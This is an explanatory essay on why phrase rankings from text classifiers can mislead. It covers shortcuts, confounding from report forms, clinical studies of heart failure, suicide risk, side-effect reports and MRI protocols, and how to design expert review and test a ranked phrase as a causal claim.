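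Pooling scores across notes can lose negation. It combines notes that report chest pain with notes that rule it out, so a high rank for "pain" may reflect the absence of pain, or just a thorough examination.

**A phrase can rank first by chance when there are thousands of candidates.** If 5,000 phrases have no effect and each average score has a standard error of 0.05, the highest score will still be around 0.18. In new documents, the same phrase would average about zero. An analyst who ranks phrases before interpreting them will therefore look at the ones whose scores chance raised the most.

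### Research on single-word shortcuts

Researchers have studied several of these failures under the name of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one collection but have no real connection to the task. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word should carry any information about the label:

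$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}\quad\text{for every word } x_i$$

On this view, even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious. A competent reader judges the whole sentence, knowing that the word also occurs in negated and sarcastic ones.

Gardner and colleagues also show why such links are so common. Suppose the people writing the examples discard a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Of the remaining examples with the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) are positive, or 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more examples the same way only makes the imbalance more certain.

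To find affected words, they compare a word's observed share p̂ in one class with the expected share p₀, given n occurrences:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

They applied this to all 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. At a significance level of 1%, about 280 words would pass by chance, so they divided the level by 28,000, which requires a z of about 5. With two equally common classes, a word that occurs 100 times would then need about 75% of its occurrences in one class, and a word that occurs 1,000 times would need about 58%.

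Many words passed, including plain ones such as "for", "to" and "there". Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model single words as input. Words with a high z raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z did. On a second collection, the difference was only about 2 points.

The test guards against chance associations but not confounded ones, so the form heading would pass easily, with a z of about 10 for non-serious reports.

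Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all single-word correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. "Pizza" and "amazing" both predict the label, but only "amazing" affects it.

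A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If negated and plain sentences are equally common, half the positive sentences might say "isn't disappointing" and half the negative ones "isn't great". Then neither the negation nor the adjective correlates with the label, although changing either one reverses the meaning. A list based on single-word counts would miss both. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define a spurious correlation without knowledge of the task. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for any method meant to find causes from the text and labels alone.

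*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that phrases can be spurious just as single words can, because a model able to exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of them.

**Finding shortcuts with a pooled ranking.** Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used a corpus-wide ranking as the starting point of a search for shortcuts:

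1. **Rank.** Pool each word's attention scores, which indicate how much weight BERT gives the word when it classifies a text, and lower the scores of rare words.
2. **Compare.** Rank the words again on a different collection for the same task, and keep those that matter in only one. "Great" should matter everywhere, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
3. **Swap.** Replace each remaining word with near-synonyms. If accuracy changes a lot, the word is probably a shortcut. This step is meant to spare words such as "delicious", which are genuine but belong to one subject.

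Three people then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table shows the share of the top 50 words they considered shortcuts.

| Reviews | After ranking | After comparing | After swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and businesses | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The first column matters most for anyone who publishes a ranking. The same method produced a list of almost entirely genuine words for films but mostly shortcuts for kitchen products, where "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" ranked near the top. An analyst could not have told from the scores alone which kind of list they had.

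The swapping step is also imperfect because it can produce unnatural sentences. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed one prediction from negative to positive, but the awkward wording of "keep loaf I made fresh" may have caused the change.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) more carefully separates whether a feature predicts a label in the corpus from whether the classifier uses that feature. A language model proposes features that might be shortcuts, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the feature. Features that predict a label go through a second test on held-out examples. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove the feature while keeping their meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

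In another collection of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when "never" was present. This shows a pattern in the corpus, but not that any model uses it. Of the ten features that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, on six. One feature, a first sentence with "always" or "every" followed by a second with "never" or "no", had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither model relied on it.

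On two collections of film reviews, the features had average odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 that Ravuru and Srivastava could test changed the model's predictions. They expected this, because sentiment words predict the label simply by expressing what the task measures. The model may still use such words, since the rewriting has to preserve the meaning and so presumably replaces one word of praise with another.

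In a check of 100 rewritten texts, 6 did not keep their correct label. Edits also change more than the target feature, and the method often removes several features at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each feature's effect.

### How two clinical studies word their findings

In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted which intensive-care patients with heart failure would die in hospital. Their model combined admission notes with measurements such as heart rate. Its AUC was 0.84 on held-out patients and 0.77 on patients from other hospitals. With the notes alone, the AUC was 0.70. The researchers ranked the tokens in the notes with integrated gradients, and one clinical expert interpreted the list.

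"Failure" and "Pain" came first. Every patient had heart failure, so "failure" probably appears in most of the notes and by itself can do little to distinguish the patients who died. It may matter in phrases such as "respiratory failure", which a list of single tokens can't show. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that negation can change the meaning of words such as "fall" and plan to account for it in future work. They also set aside "in", "to" and "with" as too common to be informative, but if the model relies on those words, leaving them out makes it appear to rely more on clinical terms than it does.

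Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, compared the notes of 4,584 US veterans who died by suicide with those of 22,657 living veterans. They matched the two groups on hospital, date and an existing risk score, which removes some obvious confounders. They also left out notes from the last six days, to avoid text about the crisis.

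The best AUC from text alone was 0.644. For high-risk patients and notes from the previous 270 days, no text-only model exceeded 0.523, barely better than chance. A word list from such a model can hardly support any claim about patients.

The word scores are indirect as well. SHAP identified the embedding coordinates that mattered most, and a word scored highly if its own coordinates were far from the note's average. Levy and colleagues did not measure how removing a word changed the prediction. They write that the top terms consistently reflected clinical themes, including explicit references to suicide. One model's list begins with "harm" and contains "suicide", "attempt" and "restraint". But the list for Clinical BigBird, which often had the highest AUC of the three language models, starts with "call", "name", "note" and "veteran" and doesn't include "suicide".

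The two papers move between kinds of claim, sometimes within a paragraph.

| Study | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A high score means "greater significance of a word to the model's prediction" | Model |
| Gao and colleagues | "Pneumonia" and "fall" carry "prognostic weight in mortality prediction" | Corpus |
| Gao and colleagues | "Failure" and "Pain" "can mirror disease severity and disability" | Domain, but not causal |
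| Gao and colleagues | The methods served "to analyze the importance of risk factors" | Unclear |
| Levy and colleagues | Language models "can extract clinically meaningful information from narrative documentation" | Corpus |
| Levy and colleagues | Words about skin or bowels may be "indirect markers of vulnerability rather than spurious signals" | Domain, hedged |

The last sentence in the table is modest in one way, because a marker need not be a cause. But "rather than spurious" rules out explanations that the study did not test. Levy and colleagues suggest that such words could reflect chronic illness, complications of an earlier suicide attempt, or withdrawal symptoms, which have very different implications for prevention. They also mention that a provider's writing style can distort the picture of a patient's risk, much as the type of reporter did in the form-heading example.

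Neither paper recommends changing anything about patients because of a ranked word, but other medical research often proposes interventions on predictors. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis and found that 32 mixed up prediction and causation. Its method was adapted from a similar review, *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021). Of 30 studies with a predictive question or method, 15 interpreted predictors as causes and 19 proposed interventions on them.

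These studies used ordinary statistics on a narrow topic, so their percentages may not apply to text models. But the ambiguity Romo and colleagues single out in the term "risk factor" does apply. Some readers take it to mean a sign of higher risk, and others a cause of it. According to Romo and colleagues, this confusion may have done harm early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers misread predictive estimates as showing that smoking protects against infection. The misreading led to fruitless research on nicotine and possibly to more smoking.

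Clearer wording takes little effort. For example, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, states that a high SHAP score for a variable is not evidence that changing the variable would change the chance of a birth.

### Uses that need no causal claim

Many users of rankings don't need the top phrases to be causes. The regulator in the form-heading example may only want to read the most serious reports first, and the heading helps with that as long as the forms stay the same. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" makes sense if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. Romo and colleagues consider it legitimate to use predictors to decide which patients need closer monitoring, provided nobody recommends changing the predictors.

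To debug a model, an analyst needs to know which phrases affect its predictions, but not whether those phrases cause anything in the world. Shetty and colleagues found the leaking examination field because it ranked too high. An implausible phrase at the top of the list is the most valuable result for debugging, and an analyst who removes odd words to make the list more readable may discard it.

Masking the shortcuts that a ranking reveals can lower accuracy, though. Wang and colleagues tested their method on short biographies of surgeons and physicians, in data that other researchers had skewed so that gender predicted the occupation. Six of the top ten words were gendered, such as "she" and "mrs.". Masking the shortcuts during training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The gap shrank because accuracy fell from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and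 only slightly for men.

The third use is to generate hypotheses. Komatsu (2026), in *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, argues that reviewers wrongly judge exploratory studies by their predictive accuracy. Doctors first recognised conditions such as Kawasaki disease from small numbers of cases, without a hypothesis to test. Komatsu suggests phrasing a result as "this pattern suggests the hypothesis that …" and naming the data and study design that could test it. Komatsu also warns that authors often describe important features as causes of disease without noticing.

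Komatsu would judge exploratory results by whether they are stable, fit existing biological knowledge and lead to testable hypotheses. Stability alone would not exclude the form heading, but biological knowledge would. Biological knowledge is a weaker safeguard against a phrase like "transferred from clinic", because a doctor could easily think of a mechanism for it.

Testing hypotheses also takes time and money, so a list full of shortcuts is a poor place to start, even if every entry has the right caveat. Still, a shortcut can be informative if the analyst asks why it predicts the label. In the regulator's data, an analyst who asked this about the heading would find a real difference between consumer and professional reports, which might be worth investigating.

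## What does review by domain experts add?

The Swedish Medical Products Agency has found a problem in its own data similar to the one in the invented example of the drug regulator with the misleading form heading. Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, ranked the words behind the predictions of four classifiers for side-effect reports. The rankings looked sensible, and people found the problem only when they read reports that the classifiers had got wrong.

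### Four classifiers for side-effect reports

Patients and health professionals send the agency reports of suspected side effects. Under the legal criteria, a reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or results in a birth defect. The report form asks about these outcomes, and staff use the answers to decide which reports to process first. Some reporters answer wrongly, so reports of serious reactions can wait longer than they should.

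Dürlich and colleagues trained the classifiers on the free text of 11,988 reports that the agency's assessors had labelled as serious or not serious. The table shows the results on 3,443 later reports.

| Model | Text used in earlier training | Serious reports found | Non-serious reports recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BERT | general Swedish | 58% | 94% |
| SweDeClin-BERT | clinical notes | 51% | 97% |
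| AER-BERT | old side-effect reports | 61% | 94% |
| GPT-SW3 | general text | 65% | 91% |

They then scored the words in 2,997 other reports with two related methods: integrated gradients, which uses one artificial text as a baseline, and expected gradients, which uses many real reports. They added up the scores of each word's pieces and averaged the results by word to rank about 17,600 words for each model. The next table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by Kendall's τ.

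| Rankings compared | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, all shared words | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Different models, assessors' filter terms only | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| Ten retrainings of KB-BERT, all words (average) | 0.65 | 0.17 |

A τ of 0.34 means that two models put about 67% of word pairs in the same order. With expected gradients, even retraining the same model produced a largely different order. The method's rankings of single words are therefore too unstable to interpret, although averages over groups of words may still be informative.

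When the classifier isn't available, assessors search for serious cases with a filter list of 47 words and word fragments, such as "epilep" and "hallucin". These match 220 words in the rankings. With integrated gradients, the matching words had average scores of 0.035 to 0.070, compared with 0.001 to 0.010 for all other words. The models showed almost no gap before training on the reports.

**Clusters.** To find broader themes, Dürlich and colleagues took the 8,000 highest-scoring words from each model and used software to group words with similar meanings. One annotator with a background in linguistics named the groups. Each group's importance was its average score μ, reduced if the scores varied a lot (σ is their standard deviation):

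$$\text{importance}=\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma}$$

Suicide, ambulance and hallucination ranked as the three most important groups with both explanation methods. However, about 90% of the words didn't fit into any group, so the groups describe only a small part of the rankings. The formula also depends on the scale of the scores. An average of 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives 0.12, but multiplying every score by ten gives 0.47 instead of 1.2. This makes the values hard to compare between models whose scores differ in size.

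The third comparison grouped words by the legal criterion they relate to. All five groups had positive importance in all four models. Death ranked first or second with integrated gradients and first with expected gradients. Birth defects ranked last, but that group contained only four words, compared with 179 for hospitalisation.

These results suggest that the models learned what the agency's staff consider serious, which is reassuring for the agency, but they are weak evidence of anything more. The agency's assessors wrote the filter terms and also labelled the training reports, with the legal criteria as their guide, so a model that imitates the labels should give high scores to the same words.

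### What close reading found

Few words had unusual scores in the misclassified reports, which made Dürlich and colleagues suspect the labels. Under a European guideline, assessors should not downgrade a report that the reporter marked as serious, even if they think nothing in it meets the criteria for seriousness. If a classifier correctly applies those criteria to the text of such a report, its prediction will therefore differ from the label.

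One assessor relabelled the 345 reports that both GPT-SW3 and SweDeClin-BERT had got wrong, using only the text available to the models. Over half the labels changed. The assessor agreed with the models on 65% of the 277 reports they had supposedly missed and 44% of the 68 they had supposedly flagged by mistake. The paper's text gives more than half for both groups, but its chart shows 44% for the second. Relabelling only the models' errors can make the models look better but not worse, because reports where they matched a wrong label still count as correct.

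The researchers then read about 130 of these reports for each model, choosing ones that contained the words whose scores differed most between right and wrong predictions. Most of those words had no obvious systematic effect. But they noticed snippets of text from the reporting form, whose fields the database had joined into one text. They could tell from the training data who used these snippets.

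| Text from the form | Occurrences | Share from consumers |
|---|---|---|
| first reaction after medication | 5,173 | 99.7% |
| reaction not treated | 3,853 | 99.8% |
| other causes of adverse reaction | 3,433 | 99.7% |
| additional information | 2,123 | 99.1% |
| other information | 1,903 | 0.1% |
| reaction treated | 1,591 | 99.4% |

With integrated gradients, "first reaction after medication" and "reaction not treated" mostly pushed predictions towards "non-serious". "Other causes of adverse reaction" had scores close to zero, although it identifies consumers just as well, so the models don't seem to use every clue about who the reporter is. "Reaction not treated" comes from the form, but a model could also reasonably use it to judge seriousness, because an untreated reaction may well be milder.

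Time words also varied with the type of reporter, but less clearly. Consumers sent 47% of the training reports, but their reports were longer, so they wrote about 59% of the text. They accounted for 89% of the uses of "sometimes" and 75% of "month", well above their share of the text, but only 64% of "day" and 47% of "minute". All of these words except "month" tended to push the prediction towards "non-serious". "Suddenly" pushed it the other way, although 69% of its uses came from consumers. The time words may therefore reflect the course of the illness as much as the writer's style.

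These patterns led Dürlich and colleagues to check performance by type of reporter. For all four models, recall, the share of serious reports found, was more than 20% lower for consumers' reports than for those from health professionals. The gap remained when they used the corrected labels. This is probably the study's most important result for a safety system, and it doesn't appear in any list of top words.

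The headings may contribute to the gap, but the study didn't measure how predictions change without them. Precision, the share of flagged reports that are serious, was also 10–20% lower for consumers' reports, which a push towards "non-serious" would not by itself explain. These reports may also be harder to classify, or contain fewer serious cases.

### A radiologist's ratings beside the model's

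In *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024) compared pooled word scores directly with an expert's ratings. Their models used a doctor's short reason for ordering a brain or head scan to select one of ten MRI protocols. The data were about 88,000 orders from Stanford. In a comparison with human readers, the best model, BioBERT, was 93% accurate and the readers were 97% accurate.

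For each protocol, the researchers averaged each word's integrated-gradients scores, dropped words that appeared in fewer than three orders and listed the top five. A radiologist rated words by how much they influenced the radiologist's own choice of protocol: 1 for strong influence, 0.5 for slight and 0 for none. The article illustrates the comparison with three protocols.

| Protocol | Both | Mainly the model | Mainly the radiologist |
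|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass or metastases | meningioma, lung, mets | post, stereo, treatment, rule, date | cyberknife |
| Seizure | seizure, epilepsy, visualase | non-specific words | hippocampus, temporal lobe |
| Stroke | frequent, specific stroke terms | generic words | cva, words for symptoms |

Talebi and colleagues attribute "rule" and "date" to bias in the model. That may be right for "date", but "rule" could come from "rule out metastases", a normal way to ask for a scan. A list of phrases would have shown whether it did. They also conclude that BERT did not recognise anatomical terms such as "hippocampus". A low average score is weak evidence for that, because the model may rely on "seizure" in the orders that mention the hippocampus.

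In a removal test, deleting the most important words lowered the F1 score from 0.89 to 0.62, while deleting the least important ones lowered it only to 0.86. This supports the scores for individual orders, but the test did not use the pooled lists that were compared with the radiologist's ratings.

As in the Swedish study, reading the errors was informative. In 15% of them, the model had failed to take the patient's age into account. For example, seizures in people over 50 often come from brain tumours, so these patients may need a different scan. A radiologist notices this omission, but a ranking would not show it because it contains only words that scored highly.

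Only one radiologist rated the words, and Talebi and colleagues acknowledge that others might rate them quite differently. In their abstract, they describe the radiologist as reviewing the model's scores, so the ratings may not have been independent of those scores.

### What an expert can and cannot judge

| Question about a ranked phrase | Can an expert answer it by reading? |
|---|---|
| What does it mean in these documents? | Yes |
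| Do two entries express the same finding? | Yes |
| Does it restate the label or follow from it? | Usually, if the expert knows how the labels came about |
| Could a confounder explain it? | Only if the expert already knows of the confounder |
| Does the model use it? | No |
| Is an unfamiliar association causal? | No |

Exact word matching can miss phrases that mean the same thing. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) compared the words models highlighted as evidence for medical codes with those human annotators marked. The best model found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases but produced few exact matches. Two of the researchers therefore checked the apparent mismatches by hand for any that had the same meaning. Scoring a phrase list by its exact overlap with a glossary will undercount agreement in the same way.

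A reviewer needs to know how the documents were produced to recognise leakage and confounding, and that knowledge may have to come from a different expert. A cardiologist can explain "syncope" but may not know that assessors can't downgrade a report or that a database joins the fields of a form.

Medical knowledge can't show whether a model uses a phrase. For this reason, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends measuring plausibility and fidelity (also called faithfulness) separately. It also separates plausibility from clinical relevance, because an explanation can look sensible without helping with the task. The doctors in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) seem to have made a similar distinction. They rated explanations based on attribution scores as the most plausible of three types, but in most cases would not have used any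 of the AI-generated explanations with a colleague.

A list also scores higher with experts when it repeats what they already know. Suppose a list of 20 phrases contains 15 familiar risk factors, three artefacts of the form and two real but unknown warning signs. A reviewer might accept only the 15 familiar factors, giving the list a score of 75%, while a list copied from a textbook would score 100%. The German care study's single-judge evaluation has the same weakness. If the analyst then deletes the rejected phrases, the two unknown warning signs are lost along with the three artefacts.

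It would be better to let reviewers sort phrases into "known", "explained by the documents or labels" and "unexplained". They can then keep possible discoveries in the last category without endorsing them. Reviewers should also see the list before anyone tidies it, because it can contain many odd entries. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) found that stop words and function words often dominated LIME's top tokens in a sample of 20 discharge summaries.

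### How readers misjudge highlighted words

Analysts often show reviewers a text in which a stronger colour means a higher score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read such colours correctly. They showed 50 online workers 150 review sentences with randomly assigned colours and collected 7,500 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how important one word in each sentence was to the model.

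Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the experiment. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly rating by their own opinion of what should matter. One participant gave a full stop only a 3 despite its red colour, saying it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

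Two further experiments, one in German and one with real integrated-gradients scores, confirmed the effect of word length. Some of the other effects appeared in only one or two of the three experiments. Showing the scores as bars removed the effect of word length.

Neighbouring words also affect how people interpret a word's score. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 100 people rated words in Wikipedia sentences. When the scores were random, the rating of a word such as "York" moved towards the score of "New", the word to its left in the same phrase, but ratings moved away from the scores of unrelated neighbours. With SHAP scores, neighbours still affected ratings, but the pattern was different and the word to the right had more influence within phrases.

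These experiments used laypeople, and the neighbouring-words paper warns that its results may not hold in other settings. Doctors who read highlighted notes might do better, or their stronger opinions might distort their ratings more. A reviewer can avoid the problem by reading the phrase in plain text, with the score as a number or bar beside it if the task requires one.

### The criticism that explanations invite confirmation bias

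Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief. Dürlich and colleagues cite *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) for the criticism that explanation methods are prone to it. A doctor who sees "chest pain" highlighted may conclude that the model reasons like a doctor, and pay less attention to punctuation that is also highlighted.

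The best experimental evidence comes from *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), in which 153 real-estate experts estimated how much features such as a balcony add to the price of a flat. Some then saw a model's price predictions, others saw the predictions with SHAP values for the features, and all gave their estimates again. The estimates changed by €299 on average among experts who saw SHAP values, compared with €165 among those who saw only predictions.

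The experts' final estimates followed the SHAP values about 50% more closely when the explanation matched their earlier belief about whether a feature raises or lowers the price. This difference did not appear for beliefs they had held with little confidence. That is a concern for expert review, because reviewers are recruited for subjects on which they have firm views.

Explanations can also make decisions worse. In a second experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest money with borrowers. Those who saw predictions with explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. The explanations had strengthened an existing distrust of very competitive borrowers, so participants too often ignored predictions that these borrowers would repay. Neither experiment involved medicine or text, so the size of the effect in a review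 of clinical phrases is unknown.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept the criticism but recommend training users and designing explanations that reduce bias. They point out that many researchers misuse p-values, which is no reason to give up significance testing. The comparison is fair, though the persistent misuse of p-values also suggests that training has limits.

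According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues doubt explanations of individual cases but see some use for explanations in describing a model's general behaviour. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases. Corpus-wide rankings fit that purpose, but a reviewer who goes through a ranking phrase by phrase still relies on intuition to judge each phrase.

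### How to run a review

A review that takes these problems into account might look like this:

1. **Record expectations.** Before showing any results, ask each expert which phrases should matter and how confident they are.
2. **Add decoys.** Mix the ranked phrases with others that did not rank highly but have similar length and frequency. Some can come from the ranking of an untrained model.
3. **Show context.** Give each phrase in several randomly chosen documents, in plain text.
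4. **Blind the raters.** Have several experts work alone, without knowing a phrase's rank, its score or whether it is a decoy.
5. **Ask separate questions.** Cover meaning, duplicates, leakage and known confounders one at a time, and allow "unexplained" as an answer.
6. **Report agreement.** Publish each rater's answers and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

In *TT-XAI* (2025), a study of a related task, three specialists rated explanations of predictions about long hospital stays without knowing which method had produced them. They gave explanations based on keywords an average of 3.15 out of 5 and those based on full notes 2.58, but only two of the three preferred the keyword version.

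The case for several raters is strong, because experts often disagree about explanations. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) had five pathologists rate texts written by language models. The reliability of a single rating, where 1 would be perfect, was at most 0.138. Averaging over all five raised it to 0.444, as the standard formula for k raters with single-rater reliability r predicts:

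$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 25 pathologists. Few projects can recruit that many, so asking clearer questions would probably help more than adding raters. Raters should agree more on whether two phrases mean the same thing than on whether an explanation is good.

Averages can also hide disagreement over individual items. The clinicians in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compared 50 pairs of explanations in random order. Their agreement was measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

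$$\kappa=\frac{P_{\text{observed}}-P_{\text{chance}}}{1-P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.04 for the quality of the reasoning, 0.18 for usefulness in practice and −0.06 for faithfulness. On faithfulness, one rater called 45 of the 50 pairs ties and another never chose a tie.

Phrase reviews need the correction for chance because raters tend to accept most phrases. If two raters each accept 90% at random, they will agree on 82% of the phrases. An observed agreement of 88% would then give a kappa of only 0.33.

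The Swedish study indirectly supports showing reviewers phrases in context, because the form snippets became visible only in whole reports. Neither that study nor the neuroradiology study included decoy phrases, and each relied on a single expert's labels or ratings. However, the untrained models in the Swedish study served a similar purpose to decoys by showing what the scores look like when a model has learned nothing about the task.

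Including decoys in the review would show how much of the reviewers' approval is due to the ranking. If reviewers accept 40 of 50 ranked phrases and 30 of 50 decoys, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 38. Even a clear difference would show only that experts associate more of the ranked phrases than the decoys with the label. Phrases that several reviewers understand but cannot explain are the most worth testing.

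## How can a ranked phrase be turned into a tested claim?

Suppose a ranking built from care assessments puts "lives alone" near the top for high care grades. Expert reviewers understand the phrase but can't explain its high rank by the form or the labels. An analyst wants to know whether living alone increases the need for care. The figures for this example are invented.

### State a claim that could turn out false

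"Living alone matters for care" is too vague to test until it specifies the people, the comparison, the outcome and the time. A testable version is that, among people over 70 living at home, those who live alone are more likely to have a high care grade a year later than they would be if they lived with someone.

The analyst should also write down rival explanations. People who live alone may apply later, when their needs are already greater. Assessors may grade them more generously. People whose needs grow may move in with relatives, which would make living alone look safer than it is.

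The work stops here if the grading rules themselves give credit for living alone, because the phrase is then part of the label.

### Turn the phrase into a measured concept

A search for "lives alone" wrongly counts "sister lives alone" and misses other wordings that assessors use, such as "single-person household" or "widowed, nobody else at home". Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call the rule that turns texts into a usable variable a codebook function in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. It can be a word list, a trained classifier or instructions for human coders. They stress that there is no single correct codebook, but that a codebook's label should match what it captures.

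Coding errors can matter a lot when the effect is small. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, prove a bound that is useful here. If Z is the true concept, Ẑ is the coded version and S is the absolute difference in outcome between texts with and without the concept, then

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min\{P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\}}$$

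If 30% of people live alone and the coding has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90, the bound is 0.10/0.70, or 14 percentage points. This worst case requires the errors to fall mostly on people with one particular outcome. Random errors usually hide a real association instead of creating a false one. When Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) flipped 10% of their concept labels at random in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, significant findings fell from 18 to 15 on one dataset and from 16 to 13 on another.

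Two people should code a few hundred notes by hand and compare the results with the automatic coding. If they can't agree on who lives alone, researchers should drop the claim. They should also set it aside, at least temporarily, if "lives alone" predicts high grades but "single-person household" doesn't. Both phrases describe the same circumstance, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the form or the writer.

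### Test it on documents the search never used

The analyst randomly splits 20,000 people into a discovery half and a confirmation half. She uses the discovery half to train the classifier, build the ranking and write the codebook, and doesn't open the confirmation half until these and the analysis plan are final. The split has to be by person, because two assessments of the same person often share copied text. Movva and colleagues had a similar problem with news headlines that appeared in several experiments, and made sure that no headline appeared in both parts of their data.

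Egami and colleagues give two reasons for splitting the data. First, it guards against overfitting, since anyone who tries many codebooks will find some that fit the noise. Second, in an experiment, if the codebook depends on which participants happened to receive which treatment, then one person's measured outcome depends on other people's treatment, and the usual formulas for causal effects no longer hold.

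They recommend equal halves by default and insist on using the test half only once. In their own immigration study, they asked 1,000 people how the government should treat a man who entered the country illegally, and found after looking at the test half that some of their topic labels were inaccurate. Relabelling would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with another 1,000 people.

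Splitting also leaves less data for each step. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) describes a partial remedy, which is to train a model on one half of the data and estimate the effect on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This works when a program does the discovery, but it is harder when a person writes the codebook, because they can't forget the first half before reading the second.

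**Correcting for the number of tests.** Suppose the analyst takes 50 concepts to the confirmation half. The Bonferroni correction, which Gardner and colleagues applied to single words, divides the usual 5% level by 50, so each concept needs a p-value below 0.001, or a z-score beyond about 3.3. A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which

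$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{50}\times 0.05$$

and accepts the k smallest. The count must include every concept tested on the confirmation half, even those that never reach the paper. It doesn't need to include the thousands of phrases that the ranking considered, because they used different people's documents.

"Lives alone" stops here if it misses the corrected threshold.

### Adjust for where the documents came from

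In the confirmation half, 41% of the people who live alone have a high grade a year later, compared with 27% of the others. But hospital assessments involve sicker people and mention living alone more often, perhaps because staff have to plan a discharge.

| High grade a year later | Lives alone | Lives with someone |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital assessments | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 920 of 2,000 (46%) |
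| Home visits | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) |
| All | 1,240 of 3,000 (41%) | 1,920 of 7,000 (27%) |

Within each source, the difference is 4 points, so the place of assessment accounts for about 10 of the original 14 points. The adjusted difference has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 6 points and a z-score of 3.7, which still passes the corrected threshold.

The same analysis should adjust for the assessor, the length of the note, the person's age and the current care grade. Some assessors always record the household and others do so only when it worries them, so it is better to compare people seen by the same assessor. Long notes mention more of everything, and assessors may write more about people with greater needs. If the difference shrinks to about zero after these adjustments, the analysis no longer supports the domain claim, although the phrase may still be useful for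 prediction.

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. If living alone leads to poor nutrition, which increases need, adjusting for later weight loss would remove part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

**Adjusted word lists.** An analyst can also build the adjustment into the search for words. Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, look for a lexicon L, a fixed number of words, that predicts the outcome Y beyond what the confounders C already explain:

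$$I(L)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid L(T),C]\,\big|\,C\big]\Big]$$

L(T) is the part of the text T that belongs to the lexicon. In the table, "lives alone" would score 0.0041 if the analyst ignored the source and 0.0003 if the analyst adjusted for it.

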